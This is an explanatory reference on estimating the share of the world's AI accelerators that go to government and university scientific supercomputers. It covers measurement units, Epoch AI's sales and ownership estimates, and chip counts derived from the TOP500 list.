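# The share of AI accelerators that goes to scientific supercomputers

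## What is being counted, and in what unit

An accelerator is a chip that applies one simple step, usually a multiplication and an addition, to thousands of numbers at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few complicated tasks quickly. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs. Technology companies buy most of the world's accelerators and use them to train and run AI models. Governments and universities also buy them for scientific supercomputers, but no official statistic shows how many.

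The same chips serve AI and simulation because both require large amounts of arithmetic. Training an AI model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). A simulation of the atmosphere divides the air into millions of boxes. It uses the current wind, temperature and pressure in each box and its neighbours to calculate the box's values a few moments later, and repeats this thousands of times. Every box needs the same formula, so an accelerator can work on many boxes at once. Specialists call the scientific side high-performance computing (HPC), which means computing on large, tightly connected machines, mostly for simulation and data analysis.

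National laboratories are government research sites whose machines run simulations too large for most universities. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee runs one such machine, Frontier, and a second, Lux, went live there in November 2026 for work ranging from nuclear fusion to weather prediction (Amir, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026). *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) profiles eleven HPC applications and benchmarks, including programs that track neutrons through a reactor, the spread of heat and the motion of molecules in a material. A weather centre runs its atmospheric simulation several times a day against a deadline, and often runs AI forecasting models alongside it. On a university cluster, many research groups share one machine for smaller jobs in chemistry, astrophysics, genetics or machine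 learning.

### The question as a fraction

The science share is the accelerators going to scientific machines divided by all accelerators, with both counted in the same unit and over the same period. A scientific machine is a computer that a government, university or public research body owns or mainly pays for, and that is used mainly for research or forecasting. The total includes data-centre accelerators shipped by every maker, including those bought by the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

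Every chip counted in the numerator must also be counted in the denominator, and the available data do not guarantee this. Epoch's sales figures cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Aurora, the supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, uses Intel accelerators, so a careless calculation would count its chips toward science but leave them out of the world total. AMD's chips are less of a problem because the AMD totals described in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) already include those delivered in 2024 for El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

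Science's share of accelerators would matter most if governments imposed a production cap, a legal or treaty limit on how much accelerator capacity chipmakers may produce in a year. Without a cap, a laboratory that wants more chips can buy them and wait while factories expand, but under a cap it would have to bid against AI companies for a fixed supply. To protect science's share with a set-aside, the part of the capped output that governments reserve for scientific machines, negotiators would need to know how large that share is.

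### Chips, money or computing power

Chips are the easiest thing to count, but they differ too much in computing power for a count alone to mean much. For example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Measuring in money has a different problem, because prices depend on bargaining power and contract terms as much as on performance. You et al. put the price of AMD's MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, at $6,000 to $7,500, and that of AMD's newer MI355X at $25,000 to $30,000. A laboratory that buys MI300As therefore accounts for a smaller share of AMD's revenue than of its chips. Amazon pays roughly $4,000 for each of its own Trainium2 chips, which are about two-thirds as fast as Nvidia's H100, a chip that sells for more than $20,000.

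Measuring computing power avoids both problems, but it requires deciding which computations count. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because AI companies now use it widely to train and run models.

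An 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values, which is enough for much of the arithmetic inside a neural network. Much scientific work needs more precision, because a simulation feeds each step's result into the next, and small rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps until they spoil the answer. Double precision (FP64) uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen decimal digits. Some programs manage with less, but scientists usually treat double precision as the standard because it makes accurate and robust results relatively easy to get, according to *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024).

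Frontier shows how much the choice of unit matters. It uses AMD's MI250X accelerator, for which AMD lists a peak of 47.9 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in double precision. NVIDIA lists 34 for the H100, so by this measure one MI250X equals 1.4 H100s. Each chip also has faster circuits that only multiply matrices, and the ratio between those is also 1.4 (95.7 teraflops against 67).

In 8-bit arithmetic, AMD lists 383 trillion operations per second for the MI250X, and NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion for the H100. NVIDIA's figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips part of the work when many of the numbers are zero. According to a footnote in an earlier data sheet from NVIDIA (2024), the speed without sparsity is half as high. The comparable H100 figure is therefore 1,979 trillion, which makes the MI250X worth 0.19 H100e. The MI250X counts for about seven times more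 in double precision than in H100e. With some 39,000 of these chips, Frontier equals about 55,000 H100s in double precision, the scientific measure, and about 7,600 in 8-bit arithmetic, the AI measure.

The gap is wider for newer chips. The table's figures for the MI250X and H100 are the data-sheet figures above, and those for two later Nvidia chips come from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026). The last two columns were calculated for this reference.

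| Chip | Double precision (teraflops) | 8-bit, without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | Worth in H100s, double precision | Worth in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 47.9 | 383 | 1.4 | 0.19 |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 1.0 | 8.8 |

Each of Frontier's chips does double-precision arithmetic 37 times as fast as a B300, but 8-bit arithmetic only one-thirteenth as fast. The B300 accounted for most of the AI computing power Nvidia was selling when Epoch AI launched its sales database, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Vendors design chips like the B300 because the AI market is much larger than the scientific one, and double-precision circuits take up silicon that AI customers would rather use for something else. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (2025) and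 *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) both describe this trade-off.

Software can work around the shortage of double-precision circuits, but specialists disagree about how far. The Ozaki scheme cuts 64-bit numbers into 8-bit pieces, multiplies the pieces on the AI circuits and reassembles the result. Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, calculates that it could raise the B300 from 1.3 teraflops to about 135. That figure is a modelled upper limit, and he concedes that the three-dimensional Fourier transform, one of the main building blocks of simulation, still runs several times slower in software than the chip's memory would allow. Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work at AMD, conclude from their profiles that the method helps only where large, dense matrix multiplications dominate, a category they put at less than 10% of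 HPC. AMD has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it competes with Nvidia partly on double precision. But the team ran emulated matrix multiplication on three current GPUs, while Matsuoka has left the end-to-end measurements for his wider claim to a later paper. Even if he is right, emulation would make H100e a fairer unit only for new chips. Frontier would still be undercounted, because it already has double-precision circuits.

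H100e has weaknesses even as a measure of AI work. Epoch calls it an "imperfect proxy" because it is based on specifications on paper. Over the latest year in Epoch's data, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. Epoch also argues that the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic rarely matters, since most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The MI250X is an exception. It performs 383 trillion operations per second in either format, and an AMD presentation (2024) shows that it does not support FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that many AI programs now use. Measured at 16 bits, Frontier would equal about 15,000 H100s, twice its H100e figure.

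Peak double precision is also an imperfect measure. Most of the programs that Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled spend their time waiting for data from memory, and arithmetic speed doesn't measure that delay.

The main estimate uses H100e because the best records of world output use that unit, and a cap aimed at AI would probably need a similar one. Chip counts and spending serve as checks. H100e makes science's share look small, especially where laboratories bought chips with strong double-precision performance.

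### One year's output or everything in use

Flow is what makers ship in a year, and stock is everything they have shipped that is still in use. The two would give the same science share if laboratories and companies had increased their purchases at the same rate, but sales to companies have grown very fast. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

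Suppose that laboratories buy 1 unit of computing power every year, while the whole market sells 10 units in the first year, 25 in the second and 62.5 in the third. Science's share of the third year's flow is 1.6%, but its share of the stock is 3.1% (3 units out of 97.5), because the stock includes purchases from years when the market was smaller.

Flow is the right measure for a cap, which would limit what factories produce each year, and the main estimate uses it. But chips for scientific supercomputers arrive in large, irregular batches. Most of El Capitan's arrived within two quarters of 2024, so a single year can give a misleading share and an average over several years is safer. Stock figures have problems too. Epoch's AMD data begin in 2024, after Frontier was already running, and Epoch does not subtract retired chips, though it expects the effect to be small.

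### Who owns the machine, and who uses it

The main estimate counts accelerators by owner, or by whoever mainly pays for them, mostly because the data don't allow a count by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that Epoch's estimates of who uses the world's computing power cover only five leading AI developers. Nobody has comparable figures for researchers. The main estimate therefore misses science done on rented commercial machines, such as a university group's work on GPUs rented from Amazon.

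Ownership is getting harder to establish. Argonne National Laboratory plans a machine named Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, according to the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Nvidia's announcement calls the arrangement a public-private partnership "including industry investments and use cases", which leaves unclear how much of the machine will be used for public research.

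Whether Solstice is counted could substantially change the figure for the year it arrives, so any estimate for that year should be given both with and without it. Its Blackwell chips could be B300s or the earlier B200s. Either would give it between 230,000 and 250,000 H100e, at least 30 times Frontier's total. In double precision, its peak speed would be about twice Frontier's with B200s, which reach about 40 teraflops each by Matsuoka's figure, but only about a fifteenth of Frontier's with B300s.

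### Weapons laboratories and company machines

El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Its simulations use much the same physics and software as open research, but the public sees little of the results. The Italian energy company Eni owns two of the world's ten fastest listed supercomputers. Companies use industrial research machines like these to run their own simulations, so the machines are closer in purpose to Frontier than to a chatbot's data centre. Eni's HPC6 uses the same chip as Frontier.

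The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, shows the effect of where the line is drawn. Its test, Linpack, has each machine solve a huge set of equations in double precision. The measured speed is the Linpack score (Rmax), and the theoretical maximum is the peak (Rpeak). Frontier scores 1,353 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) against a peak of 2,056. Two of the ten fastest machines on the June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026), China's LineShine and Japan's Fugaku, have no accelerators, so they add nothing to the science share regardless of how much science they do.

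The other eight have a combined score of about 7,220 petaflops. Four machines for open research (Frontier, Aurora, Germany's JUPITER and Switzerland's Alps) account for 53% of it. Adding El Capitan raises the share to 78%, and adding Eni's two machines raises it to 92%. The rest comes from Eagle, which Microsoft runs in its commercial cloud and is not scientific by any of these definitions.

The main estimate uses a narrow definition of science that includes the weapons laboratories. It lists them separately so that readers who think a set-aside should not cover weapons work can subtract them. A broad definition adds the industrial research machines.

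## How many accelerators are made each year, and who buys them

Chipmakers report their revenue every quarter but rarely report how many accelerators they sold, so the world's yearly output, which is the denominator of the science share, has to be estimated from revenue. Epoch AI does this in the most detailed public database of chip sales, and most of the figures below are based on its work.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

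Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, so Nvidia's figures matter most. Epoch's *Methodology* for the sales data starts from the company's accounts. These separate data-centre revenue from gaming, then divide it into networking equipment and "compute", which is mainly the chips and the servers around them. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next, and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. A little of this comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch counts 95–99% of it as hardware.

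Epoch then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives give partial figures when they present results to investors. The Hopper generation (the H100 and the H200, its successor with more memory) brought in about 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024. The Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. About another 13% came from the H20, a weakened chip for China whose export the US government blocked in April 2025.

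The last step, dividing each model's revenue by its price, has the thinnest evidence because Nvidia has no public price list. Most B200s ship in racks of 72. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack sells for $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip, while HSBC analysts estimate $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the price pays for networking gear, which Nvidia books separately, and part may go to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch estimates $33,000–42,000 for a B200 and $38,000–49,000 for a B300, which has more memory. Its range for an H100 or H200 falls from $27,000–35,000 in 2023 to $22,000–30,000 in 2025.

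Nvidia's Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending January 2025 was $11 billion, which at about $37,000 a chip means roughly 297,000 chips. About 70% of that quarter fell in 2024, which puts some 208,000 of the chips in that year. Epoch AI's quarterly table has 201,000 B200s for the last three months of 2024. Epoch runs the calculation many times with different values from each input's range, then reports the median and a 90% interval. For most chips the interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but it is narrower for Nvidia's main chips. For the 541,000 B300s sold in the third quarter of 2025, it runs from 461,000 to 638,000.

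### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted dies (pieces of silicon), and each Blackwell GPU has two. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. The totals are within 3% of each other, and the largest difference is for Blackwell, where Epoch's estimate is about 15% low.

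The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's estimate agrees with Nvidia's count partly as a result of Epoch adjusting it to agree. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which works out at $25,000 a chip. Epoch's division of the accounts assigns Hopper about $126 billion, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips, and Huang is unlikely to have rounded that down to 4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that after staff fixed a coding error in January 2026, the model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised the price assumptions slightly and the total hardly changed.

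Epoch has not closed the gap between its Blackwell count and Nvidia's, so Blackwell is the better test of its estimates. The gap is too large to be rounding, since Epoch's 2.54 million chips would contain about 5 million dies and Huang's slide showed 6 million. Epoch's model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Its Blackwell prices may also be too high, because it prices every chip as part of a rack system and Nvidia sells some outside racks for less. The size of the error matters more for the science share than its cause. Epoch rates a Blackwell at about 2.5 H100e, so Nvidia's counts come to about 11.6 million H100e and Epoch's to 10.7 million. If Huang's figures are right, Epoch understates Nvidia's computing power by about 8%.

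### The other makers

Google uses most of its TPUs itself or rents them out, and it doesn't disclose how many it has. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Epoch attributes $12–13 billion to Google. Epoch estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adding a profit margin for Broadcom of around 60% of the selling price. By this estimate, a TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it. Epoch's estimates are weakest on the mix of TPU versions, for which it relies heavily on conversations with experts. When it revised the mix and the margins in January 2026, its estimate of TPU computing power rose by 36%, while the estimated number of chips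 rose by only 5%.

The count for Amazon is better grounded, because the company announced in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch had previously estimated 2.5 million, partly from satellite images of the data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, but has since adopted Amazon's number. Amazon's revenue gave no way to check the estimate, and the size of the error is a reason for caution about any count based on buildings.

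AMD reports its AI accelerators and server processors as one revenue figure, but it disclosed that the accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch estimates their share for each later quarter from the company's remarks. For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch's figure is near the top of that range. Epoch also added a sixth company, China's Cambricon, whose 110,000 accelerators in 2025 amount to only about 29,000 H100e.

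Epoch doesn't track accelerators from Intel or start-ups such as Cerebras, or the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. It believes these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but says its research on them is limited.

The table adds up the first three quarters of 2025, the last that Epoch's published table covers in full. Epoch's table predates the Trainium correction, so the Amazon row uses Epoch's later timeline. The sums were calculated for this reference, and the columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

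| Maker | Chips, January–September 2025 (millions) | H100e (millions) | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.3 | 6.0 | 65% |
| Google | 2.1 | 1.9 | 20% |
| Amazon | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6% |
| AMD | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4% |
| All five | 7.0 | 9.2 | 100% |

### Stock and flow in 2025

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that this stock tripled during the year. The stock was therefore about 6.7 million at the start of 2025, and chipmakers sold about 13.3 million H100e that year.

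The quarterly figures give nearly the same answer. The first three quarters total 9.2 million H100e. For the fourth, Epoch AI's spending data include $32.0 billion on B300s and $15.5 billion on B200s. Dividing the spending on each listed chip by its price gives about 3.5 million H100e, and the $9 billion spent on all other chips adds roughly 0.8 million. The year's total is about 13.6 million H100e, or 9 to 10 million physical chips. The same method gives about 5.2 million H100e for 2024 and 1.3 million for 2023, though the 2023 data cover only Nvidia and Google.

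Epoch's data put the world's purchases of accelerators at $196 billion in 2025, in end-of-2025 dollars. *Narrative* (2026), from the chip-industry analysis firm TechInsights, forecast a market of $220 billion for the same year. It is unsurprising that Epoch's figure is 11% lower, because TechInsights includes AI processors that Epoch leaves out, and Epoch values TPUs at what Google pays Broadcom, well below what an outside buyer would probably pay.

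AI chips start running some time after they are sold. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the final owner then has to install the machines. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the typical lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. With a one-quarter lag, the chips that came online during 2025 are those sold between October 2024 and September 2025, about 11 million H100e.

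Rankings such as the TOP500 list a machine once it runs, whereas Epoch counts a chip when its maker books the sale. Sales grow so fast that a mismatch of one quarter changes the total by about 25%. Dividing the chips in machines listed in a given year by that year's sales therefore makes the science share look somewhat smaller than it is.

### Output in 2026

Quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT set off a rush to buy it, they grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant. It also notes that the market may have been between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by the end of July 2026.

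The newest detailed figure is for Google's chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. A year earlier it had shipped about 780,000, worth 0.8 million H100e. Computing power grew 2.5 times while the number of chips barely changed, so almost none of that growth would have counted toward a production cap on the number of chips. The new figure is consistent with Broadcom's accounts. At the TPUv7's price of about $12,000, 800,000 chips would cost $9.6 billion, and Broadcom's AI chip revenue for its quarter ending around the start of August was $16.7 billion, which also includes networking chips and sales to other customers (Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*).

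No full-year total for 2026 exists yet, but two rough calculations suggest rapid growth. In May, Epoch expected the hyperscalers to raise their investment by about 70% during the year. According to its price data, a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so together these figures imply that the computing power bought per year would grow 2.5 times. The second calculation assumes that the whole stock grows over calendar 2026 at Epoch's latest yearly rate of 2.6 times. It would then rise from 20 million H100e to 52 million, an addition of 32 million during the year.

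These are the flows for use in the rest of the reference, all calculated from Epoch's data:

| Year | Low (million H100e) | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| 2026 | 22 | 33 | 48 |

The low figure for 2025 is about 15% below the central one, the same gap as between the median and the bottom of Epoch's range for Nvidia's main chips. The high figure adds the 460,000 Blackwells that seem to be missing from Epoch's model, worth 1.2 million H100e, and an assumed 10% of the total from makers Epoch doesn't track. For 2026, the low case is double the 2025 low, the central case is 2.5 times the 2025 central figure, and the high case is triple the 2025 high. These multipliers span the two- to threefold growth that Epoch forecast in May. The 2026 range is wide because it combines the extremes, and the true figure probably lies well inside it.

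### Who buys them

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those come from its own TPUs (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026)). Epoch assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, so the ownership of those chips is easy to determine.

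Nvidia's sales are harder to divide by customer. For most of 2025 the company reported that about half of its data-centre revenue came from large cloud providers, which seem to include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle but not Meta. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data estimates each company's share using analysts' estimates and the companies' own investment figures. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. Because these customers pay perhaps 5–10% less per chip than others, Epoch raises their chip counts by 3–6%. By its estimate, the five companies together have around 60% of all Nvidia's AI computing power.

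Most scientific machines fall in the other 29%, which is about 5.8 million H100e. Of that, Chinese customers hold about 1 million through official channels, or a little over 5% of the world total. CoreWeave has about 850,000, and xAI, the AI company that SpaceX now owns, has about 550,000. Tesla has reported 120,000. Subtracting these leaves some 3.3 million H100e, about 16% of the world total, that nobody has broken down by owner.

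Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership lists US national laboratories among the holders of this remainder, along with several groups that are probably much larger. There are dozens of neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and they may own most of the Nvidia chips in the remainder. Other companies buy chips to run their own models. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects supported by governments outside the US. Companies own most of these projects, but the term could also cover a publicly owned supercomputer.

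Smuggled chips are also part of the remainder. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. Customs records are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, roughly twice the share that Chinese customers bought officially. At the top of Epoch's range, smuggled chips alone would account for almost half of the 3.3 million.

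The remainder is therefore a very loose upper limit on the science share. El Capitan, one of the largest scientific machines, has about 44,500 accelerators worth roughly 44,000 H100e, and the 3.3 million equals about 75 machines of that size. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from subtracting several uncertain estimates. An error of three percentage points in the hyperscalers' 71% would change it by almost a fifth.

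It is not a strict ceiling either, because some scientific machines fall outside it. Epoch's total omits Aurora's Intel chips. Nvidia or Huawei chips bought by Chinese research institutes are counted in the Chinese category, and Solstice, which Argonne is planning with Oracle, could be counted as Oracle's.

The market outside the hyperscalers may now be growing for reasons unrelated to science. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the five hyperscalers. Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of TPUs outright in 2026, and Broadcom has started shipping the first generation of OpenAI's own chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If both companies keep buying, the 29% could grow even if laboratories receive no additional accelerators.

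## Counting the accelerators in listed supercomputers

Subtracting the accelerators held by known commercial owners from world output left 3.3 million H100e, far more than science can plausibly hold. Counting the accelerators in individual supercomputers gives a much tighter estimate. The best public record of these machines is the TOP500, which lists the 500 fastest computers whose owners have submitted a Linpack score.

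The machine-readable June 2026 list, by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), gives each machine's name, site, maker, chip models, Linpack score, peak, power draw and year of installation. It also classifies the owner, for example as "Research", "Academic" or "Industry". It does not give the number of accelerators. The closest field, "number of processors", gives the machine's total number of cores.

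A core is a unit that can carry out its own stream of instructions. An ordinary processor has a few dozen cores. A GPU has a hundred or more blocks that Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors and AMD calls compute units. The list counts these blocks as cores and adds them to the processors' cores.

### Recovering the number of chips

The simplest source for a count is the operator. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Lux, advertises "4,000+" of AMD's MI355X accelerators. OLCF also gives double-precision speeds of 317 petaflops for the whole machine and 78 teraflops per chip, which works out to about 4,060 chips.

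Many operators don't publish an exact accelerator count. The usual way to estimate it is to take the machine's peak performance from the list, subtract the ordinary processors' share, and divide the rest by the peak performance of one accelerator. JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, is an example of how this method works and how it can go wrong.

JUPITER uses Nvidia's GH200, a package that joins a 72-core processor to a GPU of the H100 generation. The list gives its peak as 1,226 petaflops. Each processor core runs at 3 billion cycles a second and can do 16 double-precision operations per cycle, so each processor contributes about 3.5 teraflops. Nvidia's data sheet gives 67 teraflops for the GPU's matrix circuits, which Linpack relies on. The processors therefore account for about 5% of the peak, or 60 petaflops. Dividing the remaining 1,166 petaflops by 67 teraflops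 gives 17,400 accelerators.

That is about a quarter too low. JUPITER's entry lists 4,801,344 cores. Each GH200 has 72 processor cores and 132 GPU blocks, counted as a total of 204 cores, and dividing by 204 gives exactly 23,536 chips. If 204 were wrong, the division would almost certainly leave a remainder.

The peak method fails here because the data sheet's figure is based on the GPU's top clock speed, and JUPITER's listed peak isn't. That peak comes to only 52 teraflops per GH200, with the processor included. TOP500 says it calculates peaks from the processor's advertised clock rate, but owners evidently use different clock rates for their accelerators. Kestrel, at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in the US, has a peak of 67 teraflops per H100, while Microsoft's Eagle has 59. The gap is larger for Intel's Data Center GPU Max, with about 52 teraflops per chip in the University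 of Cambridge's Dawn and 31 in Aurora.

Two South Korean clusters can be used to test the core method, because their operator has published the number of chips. NHN Cloud runs 4,080 of Nvidia's B200s in one cluster, NIPA-CL1, and 2,040 in another, NIPA-CL2, according to Herald Business' *Two of Korea's top 5 supercomputers operated by single firm*. Each server holds two 36-core processors and eight B200s with 148 blocks each, for a total of 1,256 cores. TOP500 lists 643,072 cores for NIPA-CL1, which gives 512 servers and 4,096 GPUs, within half a percent of the published number. NIPA-CL2's 320,280 cores give 255 servers and 2,040 GPUs, which matches the published number exactly.

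### The largest scientific machines

The table applies the core method to eleven of the twelve largest scientific machines with accelerators. The exception is HANGANG, which the government-funded Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI) brought into service in 2026. A page on the machine, *KISTI-6*, lists 2,048 GH200 nodes, which makes 8,192 chips if each node has four. The Linpack scores support that assumption. HANGANG's 342.6 petaflops come to 41.8 teraflops per chip, the same as for Switzerland's Alps, which uses the same chip in the same model of HPE computer.

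| Machine | Country | Accelerator | Chips | H100e | Year installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | Intel Data Center GPU Max | 63,744 | 54,000 | 2023 |
| El Capitan (weapons laboratory) | US | AMD MI300A | 45,000 | 44,600 | 2024 |
| Frontier | US | AMD MI250X | 38,416 | 7,400 | 2021 |
| JUPITER | Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 23,536 | 23,500 | 2025 |
| Leonardo | Italy | Nvidia A100 | 13,824 | 4,400 | 2023 |
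| LUMI | Finland | AMD MI250X | 11,664 | 2,300 | 2023 |
| Alps | Switzerland | Nvidia GH200 | 10,400 | 10,400 | 2024 |
| HANGANG | South Korea | Nvidia GH200 | 8,192 | 8,200 | 2026 |
| Isambard-AI phase 2 | UK | Nvidia GH200 | 5,040 | 5,000 | 2025 |
| Tuolumne (weapons laboratory) | US | AMD MI300A | 4,608 | 4,600 | 2024 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | Nvidia H100 | 4,480 | 4,500 | 2023 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | Nvidia H200 | 3,328 | 3,300 | 2024 |
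| All twelve | | | 232,000 | 172,000 | |

The H100e figures here and below were calculated for this reference. The GH200 and H200 use the same generation of GPU as the H100 and count as one H100e each. The MI300A counts as 0.99, Intel's chip as 0.85 and the A100 (the generation before the H100) as 0.32. The calculated totals for Frontier and El Capitan are within 2% of the rounder counts of 39,000 and 44,500 used above.

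An entry covers the part of a machine that ran the test, which can be less than the whole. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan with 11.34 million cores in the main ranking but 11.04 million for a different test. The biggest gap in the table is for ABCI 3.0, which Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology built with 6,128 H200s, nearly twice as many as its entry covers.

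On paper, Aurora has seven times Frontier's computing power, which is hard to believe because the two machines do similar work. The HPL-MxP test offers a partial check. It solves the same kind of equations as Linpack but does most of the arithmetic at lower precision, then corrects the answer to full accuracy. TOP500 reports 11.6 exaflops (million trillion operations per second) for Aurora, 11.4 for Frontier and 7.9 for JUPITER. If JUPITER's result is used to set the scale, Aurora and Frontier would each equal about 34,000 H100s. Using those figures would raise the table's total by only about 7,000, because Aurora's figure would fall by almost as much as Frontier's would rise. The choice of measure matters more for individual years, since Aurora dominates 2023.

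The table omits LineShine and Fugaku because they have no accelerators. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, is the fastest machine on the list at 2,198 petaflops. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it is the first listed machine to exceed two exaflops using only ordinary processors. It ran the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP just 3.6 times as fast as Linpack, whereas a SoftBank cluster of B200s ran it 24.4 times as fast. Accelerators have dedicated low-precision circuits, and LineShine's low ratio suggests that its processors lack them. Japan's Fugaku runs on Fujitsu's A64FX processors. Together, the two machines account for 2,640 petaflops, about 13% of the combined score of the November 2026 list.

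### Correcting the owner types

TOP500's owner types don't separate science from commerce. "Industry" covers both Microsoft's cloud and Eni's simulation machines, and "Others" covers two cloud companies. The six largest machines that need reclassifying are:

| Machine | Owner | TOP500's type | Classified here as | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | Microsoft | Industry | Commercial cloud | 14,400 | 14,400 |
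| Maximus-02 | Core42 | Others | Commercial cloud | 5,120 | 5,100 |
| ISEG2 | Nebius | Others | Commercial cloud | 4,992 | 5,000 |
| HPC7 | Eni | Industry | Industrial research | 13,736 | 13,600 |
| HPC6 | Eni | Industry | Industrial research | 13,320 | 2,600 |
| Discovery 6 | ExxonMobil | Industry | Industrial research | 3,952 | 4,000 |

The three industrial research machines add about 20,000 H100e to the broad estimate. Smaller ones add a little more, including three belonging to the Brazilian oil company Petrobras that use chips older than the H100.

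Classifying machines by name can also cause errors. The Next Platform (2025) attributed a large new machine on the November 2025 list to Maximus, a company that provides services to the US federal government. But TOP500 lists a later machine, Maximus-02, under the cloud company Core42, so the earlier one probably belongs to Core42 too. Its name could have led someone to count it as a government computer.

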